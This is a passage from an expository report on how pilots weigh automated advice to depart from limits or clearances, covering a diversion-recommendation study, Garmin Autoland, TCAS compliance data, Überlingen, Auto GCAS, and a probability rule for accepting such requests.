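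### A recommendation that left out the traffic

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) set a similar trap for 32 professional pilots, who had to choose where to divert when they couldn't reach their destination. Thirty of the pilots were first officers, and the group had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew alone in a simulated Airbus A320, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel.

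The researchers divided the pilots into four groups of eight. One group had only the list, and another got up to three recommended airports when an emergency began. A third group got no recommendations, but the tablet highlighted possible problems in yellow or red from the start of the flight. The last group had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

Every pilot flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the system's top recommendation. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, and 31 chose Casablanca, which the system also recommended. Almost all the pilots without AI chose Casablanca too, so the others' agreement with the system doesn't show that they deferred to it. Fourteen pilots said they would generally have preferred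 Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also be heading there. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table, and had encouraged them to think beyond it. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was already running out of room. The pilots who chose Hanover were therefore the ones who had not considered the traffic.

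| What the tablet provided | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | p-value for choosing Hanover, compared with list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.14 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.28 |

The p-values come from one-sided Fisher's exact tests, which suit small groups. For example, seven of the 16 pilots in the first two groups chose Hanover. If the recommendations made no difference, the chance of at least six of those seven being in the recommendations group would be 232 in 11,440, or about 2%.

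That is reasonable evidence that recommendations led more pilots to choose the wrong airport, but it doesn't establish how many more. The pilots with recommendations chose Hanover six times as often, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39 times. The researchers also made three comparisons with the list-only group, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance. A standard correction for this raises the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.06.

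The evidence about what the pilots were thinking is weaker. Seven pilots with only the list avoided Hanover, but two of them didn't mention traffic, so some may have avoided the trap by luck. Among pilots who did mention traffic, the comparison is five against two, and a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

It is also unclear whether highlights are safer than recommendations. The difference between six pilots choosing Hanover and four could easily be due to chance. Highlights can mislead pilots too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, the other main choice. Pilots without highlights dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it, but several who saw it marked in red found the marking hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe.

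Two pilots in the recommendations group thought of traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, as opposed to starting from a recommended answer and checking backwards. Pilots who reason forward can still use a recommendation to confirm or challenge their own plan.

Independent thinking didn't clearly slow pilots down in this study. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster than those with only the list, and pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with highlights. In the medical emergency, pilots with both recommendations and highlights decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for that difference was weak. Many pilots had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the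 recommendation only had to confirm their plan.

The experiment tested flawed advice, and pilots were not asked to exceed an operating limit. However, one participant wanted the system to judge when an incident was serious enough to land somewhere "even if I am now busting a limit". Such a system would advise pilots to exceed a limit, which is the kind of request this report covers. The Hanover result suggests that pilots should form their own view of the emergency before reading the advice.

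### Refusing too readily

In 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case in which people rejected a machine that was right. By its account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

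According to Mosier and colleagues, researchers have documented overreliance among professional pilots more often than disuse. Disuse may be harder to document. Investigators can reconstruct how a pilot followed bad advice into an accident, but probably nobody investigates when a pilot ignores a better route and lands twenty minutes late.

How operators respond to an automated aid depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. The NASA review describes simulated drone operations in which operators began to ignore an aid that gave many false alarms, and so missed real failures. When the aid instead missed many failures, operators watched the raw readings more closely and neglected their other tasks. They also responded to its alarms faster, apparently without verifying them. An operator can therefore accept an aid's alarms too readily while also spending too much time checking for failures it has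 missed.

Other studies in the review found that people lose more trust when a machine fails at something they find easy. This could explain Dunn's reaction to the closed runway, which any pilot would have spotted. But the software's mistake is weak evidence of how well it calculates landing distances.

People are more forgiving of a machine that seems too cautious. In a 2007 experiment by Lees and Lee, false alarms reduced trust and compliance, but alarms that people considered merely unnecessary increased both. Exceeding a limit usually looks less cautious than staying within it, so people might not be as forgiving of a machine that requests to do so.

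Kahn and colleagues tried to measure wrong acceptance and wrong refusal in the same task. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

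In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The adjustment matters because people who can't tell the aircraft apart have a fairly good reason to take advice, and the public had scored only 52% in practice, about the same as guessing, while the cadets had scored 77%.

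The cadets also responded to evidence about the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told that it had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is close to what justified reliance requires, although a description of past testing does not show whether a particular piece of advice is right.

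The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make refusal by far the more common error. But these rates seem badly inflated, because the paper appears to include trials in which the advice simply matched the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper counts 516, which is nearly all of them.

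If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so the reported figure would mean that cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times out of ten. The figures for following wrong advice are more trustworthy, because those participants changed their answers.

Even the sounder result has limits. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. The study also can't show that military training caused the difference.

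Policymakers have worried mostly about people trusting automation too much. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also warns that relying on AI tools can encourage this bias. Training that only taught people to be suspicious could reduce it but produce more captains who, like Dunn, refuse too readily.

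### Two conscious pilots and "pilot incapacitation"

On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on their oxygen masks. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, a system that can choose an airport and land without a pilot, then took control, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed safely. It was the system's first use in a real emergency.

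On the way, a synthetic voice repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation". Both pilots were conscious, and they had decided to leave the system engaged.

That decision exceeded a published limit. The Air Current, an aviation news site, quotes the aircraft's flight manual supplement as restricting Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The automation had begun an action outside its approved use, and the crew could accept it by doing nothing.

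The crew may have had an earlier chance to refuse. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system on the first three aircraft types with Autoland checks whether a pilot responds after an automatic emergency descent, and takes over only if nobody does. If the King Air's system works the same way, the crew either missed this check or let it run out.

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, defended the crew in a statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. The aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and the pilots didn't know why it had lost pressure. The system was "all-or-nothing", so they could not use only part of it. The operator cited the pilot in command's emergency authority and said the crew monitored the system and were ready to take over.

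Because Autoland was all-or-nothing, the pilots could not refuse one part of it without losing the rest. The Air Current reports that one of the pilots said over the radio that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency. Another voice explained that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. To tell the tower that they were conscious, the pilots would have had to give up the automation in the middle of an emergency.

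In *He Says, She Says*, Casey and Casey, a married couple who are both flight instructors, disagree about the pilots' decision to leave the automated system alone. Joe Casey, who has run thousands of decompression exercises, says the pilots who cope best take the controls first and use automation afterwards, while the worst start pushing buttons and often push the wrong ones. He worries that praise for this landing will encourage pilots to start with the buttons. But these pilots left a working system alone, and his experience with pilots who push buttons doesn't show that this is dangerous.

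Deanna Casey thinks the crew made a correct decision, though not the only correct one. She would probably have flown the aircraft herself, and she expects future training to steer conscious pilots towards switching Autoland off. They could then choose the airport and runway and explain the situation to controllers, which in this case would have made some of the emergency response unnecessary.

A reader commenting on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* made a more specific criticism of the route, pointing out that the system held the unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet across the mountains for about ten minutes, when lower ground to the west would have allowed an earlier descent. But the same reader noted that the crew might still pass out after a loss of pressure, which is a good reason to engage Autoland. A pilot with a faulty oxygen mask may not notice the problem in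 time to press a button.

Autoland also has the kind of blind spot that caught pilots in the Hanover scenario. According to the FAA, it doesn't avoid other traffic, check notices of closed runways or change its route when controllers ask. The tower made up for this by keeping other aircraft away and sending emergency vehicles. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* reports that controllers expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. The false message about the pilots probably made the landing safer for them, but it disrupted others using the airport.

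Garmin and the regulators had accepted lower reliability for Autoland than for airliners' automatic landing systems because they assumed that the pilots would be unable to fly, in which case even a fairly unreliable system is much better than nothing. To be worth using when two conscious pilots are aboard, the system has to fly better than they do, and its certification did not address that comparison.

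The crew's readiness to take over is the best evidence that their reliance was justified. They would presumably have noticed a steep dive or a turn towards a mountain. They might have missed subtler problems, because the manual supplement described the system only in general terms and did not mention that it cannot abandon a landing and go around. A pilot who didn't know this might have waited for the system to go around if a vehicle had driven onto the runway. The crew's decision looks defensible, but they lacked some of the information they needed to supervise the system well.

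AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) reports that Autoland is now available on several kinds of aircraft, including twin-engine jets, so more pilots may soon face the same choice. Garmin has said it is learning from the event. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the FAA had opened an investigation. The NTSB said it was gathering information to decide whether to open one. Neither agency appears to have published a finding. The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may activate Autoland and that pilots may not use it outside an emergency. That doesn't settle whether two healthy pilots in a real emergency may leave it on.

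## Collision warnings that tell pilots to leave their clearance

An airliner is level at its assigned altitude when a synthetic voice in the cockpit calls "Climb, climb". The pilots have heard nothing from the controller and can see nothing unusual outside. The call is a resolution advisory from TCAS, the collision avoidance system. Few machines in airline service so plainly direct a crew to break a procedural limit. Regulators require the crew to obey it without first asking the controller or working out whether the climb is necessary.

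### How TCAS picks a direction

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, and the closing speed from how that distance changes. It can then estimate how much time is left:

time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed

Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, so when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart, they have about 35 seconds before they meet. TCAS also checks whether their altitudes will be too close, and issues a resolution advisory only if both tests indicate a threat. These advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance that IATA, the airlines' trade association, wrote with the European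 air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. A milder alert, "Traffic, traffic", normally comes first so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and get ready.

TCAS gives only vertical instructions. It projects the results of a climb and a descent, and generally chooses the direction that leaves more room. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate by data link. The first to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. TCAS reassesses every second, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory until it announces "Clear of conflict".

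These calculations depend on how quickly pilots respond. The designers assumed that a pilot would start the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerate vertically at 0.25 g until the aircraft reached the required rate, normally 1,500 feet a minute. For a reversed or strengthened advisory, they assumed two and a half seconds and 0.35 g.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets a climb advisory 25 seconds before its closest point to another aircraft. After the five-second delay, the aircraft takes about three seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, and by the closest point it has gained about 460 feet. If the pilot spends another five seconds thinking, the aircraft gains only about 335 feet. If the other aircraft descends promptly as instructed, that adds 460 feet of separation.

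### The case for obeying without fresh judgement

To check the advisory properly, a pilot would have to find the other aircraft, estimate its path and perhaps call the controller. Any of these could use up most of the available time.

The controller may not have better information than TCAS about an imminent collision. TCAS measures the distance between the aircraft directly and updates its assessment every second, while the radar data that EUROCONTROL has used to study these encounters refreshed every four seconds. Controllers have some information that TCAS lacks, such as where each aircraft is cleared to go, but it is more useful for keeping aircraft apart over the next ten minutes than for separating two that may collide in 25 seconds.

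The other crew is also relying on the pilot to comply. If its TCAS has issued a descend advisory, that crew is descending on the assumption that this aircraft will climb, or at least not descend. The pilot might have a sensible reason to prefer descending, but the other crew can't know it.

The benefit is large if crews follow the warnings. IATA estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth, and that fitting it to one aircraft cuts that aircraft's risk to less than a third, whatever equipment other aircraft carry.

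The main argument against automatic obedience is that many advisories are unnecessary. Suppose a controller has cleared one aircraft to climb to 33,000 feet and another to descend to 34,000. They will level off 1,000 feet apart, as they should, but TCAS has no information about their clearances. If the aircraft approach those altitudes quickly, TCAS projects their current paths, predicts a collision and tells one or both crews to level off.

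Unnecessary advisories are common. "Level off" made up about 65% of the advisories in EUROCONTROL's main study, though not all of those were unnecessary. A crew that obeys an unnecessary one usually just levels off slightly early. This does little harm, which is partly why obeying advisories without judgement is a good policy.

Designers can also prevent some of these advisories. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that reduces the vertical speed automatically if a traffic alert sounds as the aircraft nears its target altitude. The aircraft then approaches the altitude gently enough that TCAS often does not issue an instruction.

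### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. A single controller in Zurich was handling both planes and covering two workstations while maintenance limited his equipment. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend.

Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, according to *Why Should I Obey a Machine?*, a CASTAC essay by a social scientist working on a NASA project. The 757 crew obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft were now descending.

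An appendix to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, records what the Tupolev crew said. One pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The 757 crew reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision, and five seconds later the Tupolev crew received a TCAS command to increase their climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

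The controller's instruction would have worked if the 757 had stayed level, and TCAS's instructions would have worked if both crews had followed them. Even if the Tupolev crew had ignored both the controller and TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the 757's descent would probably have left several hundred feet between the aircraft. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed a controller who didn't know what TCAS had instructed.

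The Tupolev crew had some reason to trust the controller. His instruction came first, so they had already begun to descend when TCAS contradicted it. They had studied TCAS on paper but had not practised with it in a simulator. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU also found the international rules ambiguous, which had led national regulators and equipment manufacturers to interpret the required response differently.

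The same problem had arisen 17 months earlier in a near miss between two Japan Airlines aircraft over Japan. A controller mistakenly told one aircraft to descend, and its crew obeyed despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The other aircraft was descending on its own TCAS advisory. A violent last-second manoeuvre to avoid a collision injured about 100 people.

These cases are strong evidence for having one agreed rule, but weaker evidence that the rule should always be to follow TCAS. Requiring everybody to follow the controller would also have prevented one crew from following TCAS while the other followed the controller. However, that rule would fail when the controller misses a conflict, which is the situation TCAS was designed for.

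### The rule and its exceptions

According to Airbus (2023), national authorities and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, gave TCAS instructions precedence over air traffic control after Überlingen. As IATA summarises the present rule, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

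Once a pilot reports responding to an advisory, the controller should not try to change that aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. After "Clear of conflict", the crew returns to the last assigned altitude or gets a new clearance, and the controller takes over again.

The rule therefore lets a crew depart from its clearance only to follow the collision warning and only for a short time, as the FAA's standing permission from 1995 did in the United States. A crew that keeps climbing after the conflict is over may fly into the path of a third aircraft.

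If following a TCAS advisory would conflict with a stall, wind shear or ground proximity warning, the pilot should respond to that warning first. This order is set in advance, so pilots don't have to weigh the two dangers against each other. For example, if TCAS advises a climb when the aircraft is already close to stalling, raising the nose could make it stall and fall towards the aircraft it is trying to avoid.

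The broader exception, for cases where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, leaves more to judgement. For instance, a crew with a failed engine may be unable to climb at the required rate. But the rule would have little effect if pilots could use the exception whenever they thought an advisory was unnecessary. IATA warns pilots not to assume that an aircraft they can see is the one that triggered the alert.

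TCAS also has limits near the ground. It gives no descend advisories below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and no resolution advisories at all below about 1,000 feet. On January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew heard a traffic alert but, by design, received no instruction from TCAS on how to avoid the helicopter.

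### What pilots do when the advisory comes

Pilots don't always comply, even when the rule is clear. EUROCONTROL studied how crews responded to advisories, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace that covered more than nine million flight hours. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021), by two of the organisation's specialists, reports from the study's first edition that pilots correctly followed only 38% of advisories. It also gives a calculated rate of about one advisory every 6,600 flight hours, so a pilot flying 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

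The widely quoted 38% figure partly reflects a strict scoring method. The current edition of *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and scores most of them in two ways. Method A tests whether the aircraft has reached the vertical speed that TCAS requires. Method B tests whether it has changed its vertical speed as much as it could have, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and an acceleration of 0.25 g after that.

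For example, TCAS might tell the pilot of an aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute to level off. If the pilot reacts exactly as the designers assumed, then after eight seconds the aircraft has had only three seconds to slow its climb and is still rising at about 650 feet a minute. Method A can count that pilot as flying in the wrong direction, while Method B counts the pilot as following the advisory.

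| Response | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 37.9% | 55.1% | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31.4% | 28.4% |
| No measurable response | Included in "too weak" | Included in "too weak" | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Method B is fairer to the pilots at eight seconds. Under Method A, a third of them flew in the wrong direction, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it overcounts these cases, and Method B shows almost none. Even under Method B's more generous scoring, crews properly followed only a little over half of the advisories.

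The two eight-second results cover slightly different sets of advisories. Method A's includes 1,032 and Method B's includes 894, apparently because the summary for Method B left out the shorter level-off advisories. In the study's more detailed breakdown, which includes them, pilots followed 561 of 1,029 advisories (54.5%), so the omission makes almost no difference.

Pilots complied much less often when a TCAS advisory required a larger change. Under Method B, they followed about 63% of level-off advisories in that breakdown, but only 31% of instructions to climb or descend.

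The most relevant cases are the 38 aircraft that were flying level when TCAS issued a climb or descend advisory, since following it would normally have meant leaving an assigned altitude. After eight seconds, two were following the advisory, 11 were responding weakly, 24 showed no measurable response and one was moving in the wrong direction. Because of the radar delay, some of these pilots had had up to 11 seconds to respond. The sample is small and the radar data can't show why so few were following the advisory, but it gives little support to the idea that crews will readily leave their altitude on a machine's instruction.

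The danger this caused is harder to establish. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at a small set of encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The vertical gap averaged about 460 feet in seven encounters where the pilot followed a climb or descend advisory, and about 280 feet in 26 where the pilot did not respond. In one of those 26, the gap was 24 feet. The difference is in the expected direction, but the encounters may have differed in other ways, and seven cases are too few to measure the benefit of obeying.

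### "I can see the other aircraft"

Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots worldwide. About 37% had received a resolution advisory in the previous five years, and 15% of those said they had not followed one. Of the pilots who had not complied, 46% made no manoeuvre, 35% responded too weakly, 13% responded too strongly and 6% went in the opposite direction.

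The most common reason pilots gave for refusing an advisory, cited by 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it visually. Another 15% said the advisory was too short, and 11% mentioned being close to the ground. Only 5% said they didn't trust TCAS, so distrust explains few of the refusals.

Not following an advisory can feel reasonable on a clear day near an airport. A pilot who has been watching a small aircraft pass safely below may think the TCAS advisory is just a late alert about that aircraft. Almost half of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 14% of those they followed, which fits this explanation. But the radar study also found many poor responses at high altitude, where pilots have less chance of seeing and judging the other aircraft.

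The aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one TCAS has detected. Pilots also find it hard to judge from a distance whether another aircraft is slightly above or below them, especially at night. Even if a pilot has identified the right aircraft and judged its present path correctly, its crew may be about to change that path in response to their own TCAS. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's captain had seen the 757, according to the BFU's timeline, but the crew did not realise until too late that the 757 was descending too.

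The survey relies on pilots remembering and admitting what they did. Its figure of 15% is far below the 45% of advisories that crews failed to follow properly under Method B. Some pilots may have been reluctant to report a mistake, but others probably thought they had complied even though they had climbed too slowly.

### False alerts near Washington

The rule is hardest to defend when there is no other aircraft. On the morning of March 1, 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport received TCAS alerts about traffic that did not exist. The collision with the Army helicopter had happened only a month earlier, so the crews had good reason to take the alerts seriously.

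The Washington Times (2025) reported that at least a dozen flights were affected between 6 and 10 a.m. One pilot told controllers, "We had to dive a little bit." The pilot said the crew had seen nothing apart from the TCAS display. The FAA confirmed that no other aircraft were in the area and that some crews had abandoned their landings. According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), which cited an FAA briefing, there were ten false resolution advisories and three go-arounds during the first week of March.

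According to the letter, the FAA traced the interference to equipment for detecting or stopping drones that the Secret Service had switched on at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain radio frequencies with filtering, but said the Secret Service had operated it outside those conditions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy and the Secret Service had tested counter-drone technology on the same radio band as TCAS, despite an FAA warning, and that the acting head of the FAA agreed.

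Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone systems in the Washington area that day. That denial may not cover every way the equipment could have been used, because the House letter also asked whether it had been part of a response to a suspected drone.

The crews who obeyed were still right to do so. They had a few seconds, an instruction from a system with a good record and no reliable way to tell a false target from an aircraft hidden by cloud or the cockpit window frame. Refusing would have risked a collision, when obeying a false warning would probably have meant only an uncomfortable descent or another approach.

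That comparison is less favourable near the ground. A sudden descent on approach leaves less room for error, and go-arounds have their own risks. The altitude limits on TCAS advisories and the priority given to ground proximity warnings reduce this danger, but a false alert can still cause harm.

The RNT Foundation's *False warnings for aircraft landing at Reagan National in D.C* (2025) warned that repeated false alerts could eventually lead pilots to mishandle real ones. A pilot who hears that the last three alerts were false has a reason to doubt the fourth, and the next section explains how much that evidence should count. But a real aircraft might have triggered the fourth, and the crew has no more time to check than the earlier crews did.

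Controllers and regulators have more time than pilots do. After several reports of phantom traffic, a controller can warn approaching crews and leave larger gaps between aircraft while the FAA looks for the source and gets it switched off. If regulators decide TCAS has become unreliable in an area, they can tell crews in advance to use it there only for traffic alerts. Individual pilots would then not be deciding in the last 25 seconds whether to ignore a warning.

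Following warnings automatically also creates a security risk, because anyone who can imitate the right signals might be able to make an airliner climb or descend. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that researchers had created false TCAS targets with specialised radio equipment, though it considered an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. The events in Washington showed that unintentional interference could have a similar effect.

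### When the autopilot obeys

Since pilots often respond late or weakly, Airbus has built aircraft that can respond for them. On these aircraft, the autopilot prepares when a traffic alert sounds and follows the resolution advisory if one comes. It aims for a vertical speed 200 feet a minute beyond the minimum that TCAS requires, or for zero if the advisory is to level off. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, the autopilot starts the manoeuvre within three to five seconds, at 0.15 to 0.25 g. When the conflict is over, it guides the aircraft back towards the selected altitude.

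Airbus has in effect moved TCAS from management by consent to management by exception. If a startled pilot freezes on an ordinary aircraft, the advisory isn't followed, but on one of these Airbuses the autopilot follows it unless the pilot intervenes. The crew should still watch the vertical speed and take over if the autopilot doesn't achieve the rate the advisory requires.

In a 2011 trial in Toulouse, automatic response cut the delay to four seconds or less, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011). SESAR is a European programme for modernising air traffic management. Airbus also analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. Airbus treats this as a sign of confidence in the function. Some crews may also have left it on because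 they were too surprised to do anything else, though leaving it on was the right response.

Neither result shows how many collisions automatic response would prevent, and neither do Michalski and Drozdowski's radar data. Under Method B, A320-family crews followed 61% of advisories and Boeing 737-800 and -900 crews followed 54%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also did not separate aircraft with the automatic function from those without it. By September 2021, only about a third of A320-family aircraft and A330s had it switched on.

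Automation can't correct a false advisory. Near Washington, an autopilot connected to TCAS would have followed the false instructions more promptly and smoothly than a pilot. That might have avoided some overreactions, but the aircraft would still have manoeuvred unnecessarily.

### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

Airbus's function still follows a warning that the crew can hear and overrule. The US Air Force has gone further with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which it began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. If a pilot is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval.

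Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the recovery path the aircraft could fly from its current position and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot. An F-16 can withstand 9 g, so the manoeuvre stays well within its structural limits. Auto GCAS overrides the pilot rather than requesting to exceed a limit, but it is a useful test of when a machine should be allowed to act first.

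The system's developers ranked its three requirements. Doing no harm came first, not interfering with the pilot's mission came second, and preventing collisions with the ground came third, even though preventing collisions was the purpose of the project.

"Do no harm" means the system must not put a safe aircraft in danger. For example, if its position or terrain data are unreliable, it should leave the controls alone. The original MCAS on the 737 MAX would have failed this requirement.

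"Do not interfere" is particularly important for fighter pilots, who often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up whenever the ground looked close would ruin their attacks, and they would soon switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until a pilot in control would almost certainly have pulled up already. Pilots can also override it.

In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft rolled and dived at full power while the instructor, in another F-16, shouted at the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student woke up during the recovery. A warning could not have saved the aircraft, because the student could not respond to it.

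The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. This is better evidence than most counts of accidents avoided, because in a case like the student's, recordings show the aircraft heading for the ground and the pilot not recovering. There is little doubt that it would have crashed without the system.

An airliner's collision avoidance system can't meet the same standard of non-interference. Auto GCAS can wait until the last few seconds because the ground doesn't move and an F-16 can pull up hard. An airliner that responds as TCAS's designers assumed needs more than 18 seconds to move 300 feet. TCAS therefore has to act while there is still a good chance the aircraft would have missed each other anyway, so even a perfectly working system will sometimes send crews off their assigned altitude unnecessarily.

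## How to weigh a single request: probability, cost and the shuttle engine case

Regulators have already decided that airline crews must follow a TCAS warning when it conflicts with a clearance. No such rule covers most requests to exceed a limit, so the operator has to compare the mistake of refusing a breach that would have prevented harm with the mistake of allowing one that only causes harm.

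### Three quantities

Call a breach necessary if accepting it would lead to less harm than refusing it, given what is really happening. An operator who can only accept or refuse then faces four possible outcomes:

| | Breach is necessary | Breach is unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Some harm may remain (R) | The breach causes harm (C) |
| Refuse | The full harm occurs (H) | No harm |

Let p be the chance that the breach is necessary. On average, accepting leads to harm of pR + (1 − p)C, and refusing leads to harm of pH. If B stands for H − R, the harm that a necessary breach avoids, accepting is better when

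pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C / (B + C). If B and C are equal, the operator should accept only when the breach is more likely than not to be necessary. If B is ten times C, a 9% chance is enough, and if B is a thousand times C, a 0.1% chance is enough.

Suppose a crew smells smoke, as the crew of Swissair Flight 111 did, and the planning software recommends landing at once, above the maximum landing weight. Ignoring a real fire would be so much worse than making an unnecessary overweight landing that the crew should probably accept, even if it thinks the smell is most likely a burnt meal in the galley. An uncleared climb to save fuel risks a collision for a small benefit, so the crew should refuse unless it is almost certain that there is no other traffic.

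The operator can use this rule without assigning a dollar value to a life or a landing gear, because only the ratio of B to C matters. Estimating p is usually harder than estimating that ratio.

### Why an accurate system can usually be wrong

It is tempting to read p off the system's accuracy. If a system detects 95% of the situations that call for a breach, a request from it might seem 95% likely to be right. But p also depends on how often such situations arise, which statisticians call the base rate. Bayes' rule combines the two:

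p = db / [db + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of real needs the system detects, and f is the share of other cases in which it makes a request.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a breach is necessary in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and the system detects 95% of these but also makes a request in 1% of the rest. In 100,000 cases:

- A breach is necessary in 100, and the system makes a request in 95 of them.
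- A breach is unnecessary in 99,900, and the system makes a request in 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 requests are right, so p is about 8.7%. The operator should accept only if B is more than about 10.5 times C (999/95).

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that collisions are so rare that most of a car's collision warnings could be false, even if the warning system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate.

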